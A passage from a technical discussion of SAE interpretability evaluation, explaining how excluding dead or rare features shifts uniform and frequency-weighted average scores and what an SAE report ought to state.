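Evaluators also leave out features before they score anything, usually because the features are dead or have too few examples. If they exclude a share $e$ of the features, the average over all features is

$$\bar s_{\text{all}} = (1-e)\,\bar s_{\text{kept}} + e\,\bar s_{\text{excluded}}$$

The uniform average depends on whether dead features are left out or scored as zero. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, 65% of features were dead. If the living features scored 0.8 on average, the uniform average would be 0.8 without the dead features and 0.28 with them scored as zero. The lower figure is relevant to someone paying for the whole SAE, and the higher one to someone who only looks at features that fire. The frequency-weighted average is the same either way because dead features have no weight.

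For features that fire but are too rare to test, the last term is unknown, and it can greatly change the overall score. In their sensitivity study, Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of features in the widest SAEs, mostly for reasons other than rarity. The remaining features had an average sensitivity of about 0.86, so the average over all features could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97.

Rare features don't necessarily lower the average. In the Boltz-1 study, 17 of 141 features (12.1%) counted as interpretable. Some of its analyses required at least 20 firings per feature, which only 136 features had. Two of the other five were interpretable, including the kinase feature. Without these five, the interpretable share drops to 11.0%.

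Excluding rare features can change which SAE looks better. Suppose half of one SAE's features are rare and score 0.9, and the other half are common and score 0.6. Their uniform average is 0.75. A second SAE has only common features, which all score 0.7. If the evaluator drops the rare features, the first SAE's average falls to 0.6, and the second SAE looks better.

Smith and colleagues say that their earlier studies combined uniform sampling with a minimum frequency. Frequency weighting makes such a minimum matter much less. If the features below the minimum produce 1% of the firings and scores run from 0 to 1, leaving them out can't change the frequency-weighted average by more than 0.01.

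The survey's comparison of quarters also included only features that fired in at least 80 text sequences. Zhang and Wang typically sampled 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a feature had to fire in at least 5% of them. If firings are spread evenly, that means firing on at least about 0.3% of tokens. The volcano feature would fire in two or three of the 1,600 sequences. Even the least active quarter in the survey therefore contains fairly frequent features, so the gap of 2.3 points doesn't show whether rare features are clearer than frequent ones.

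A report on an SAE should state its width, the size of the text sample, the threshold for firing and the number of features that never fired. It should also give the minimum number of firings, how many features fell below it, how many the evaluator excluded for other reasons, and how many of the remaining features were scored. It is also useful to report the share of firings that come from the features kept, which can be very different from the share of features kept. On the fitted curve for the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, the survey's cutoff would keep about a fifth of the features, but these produce about four fifths of the firings.
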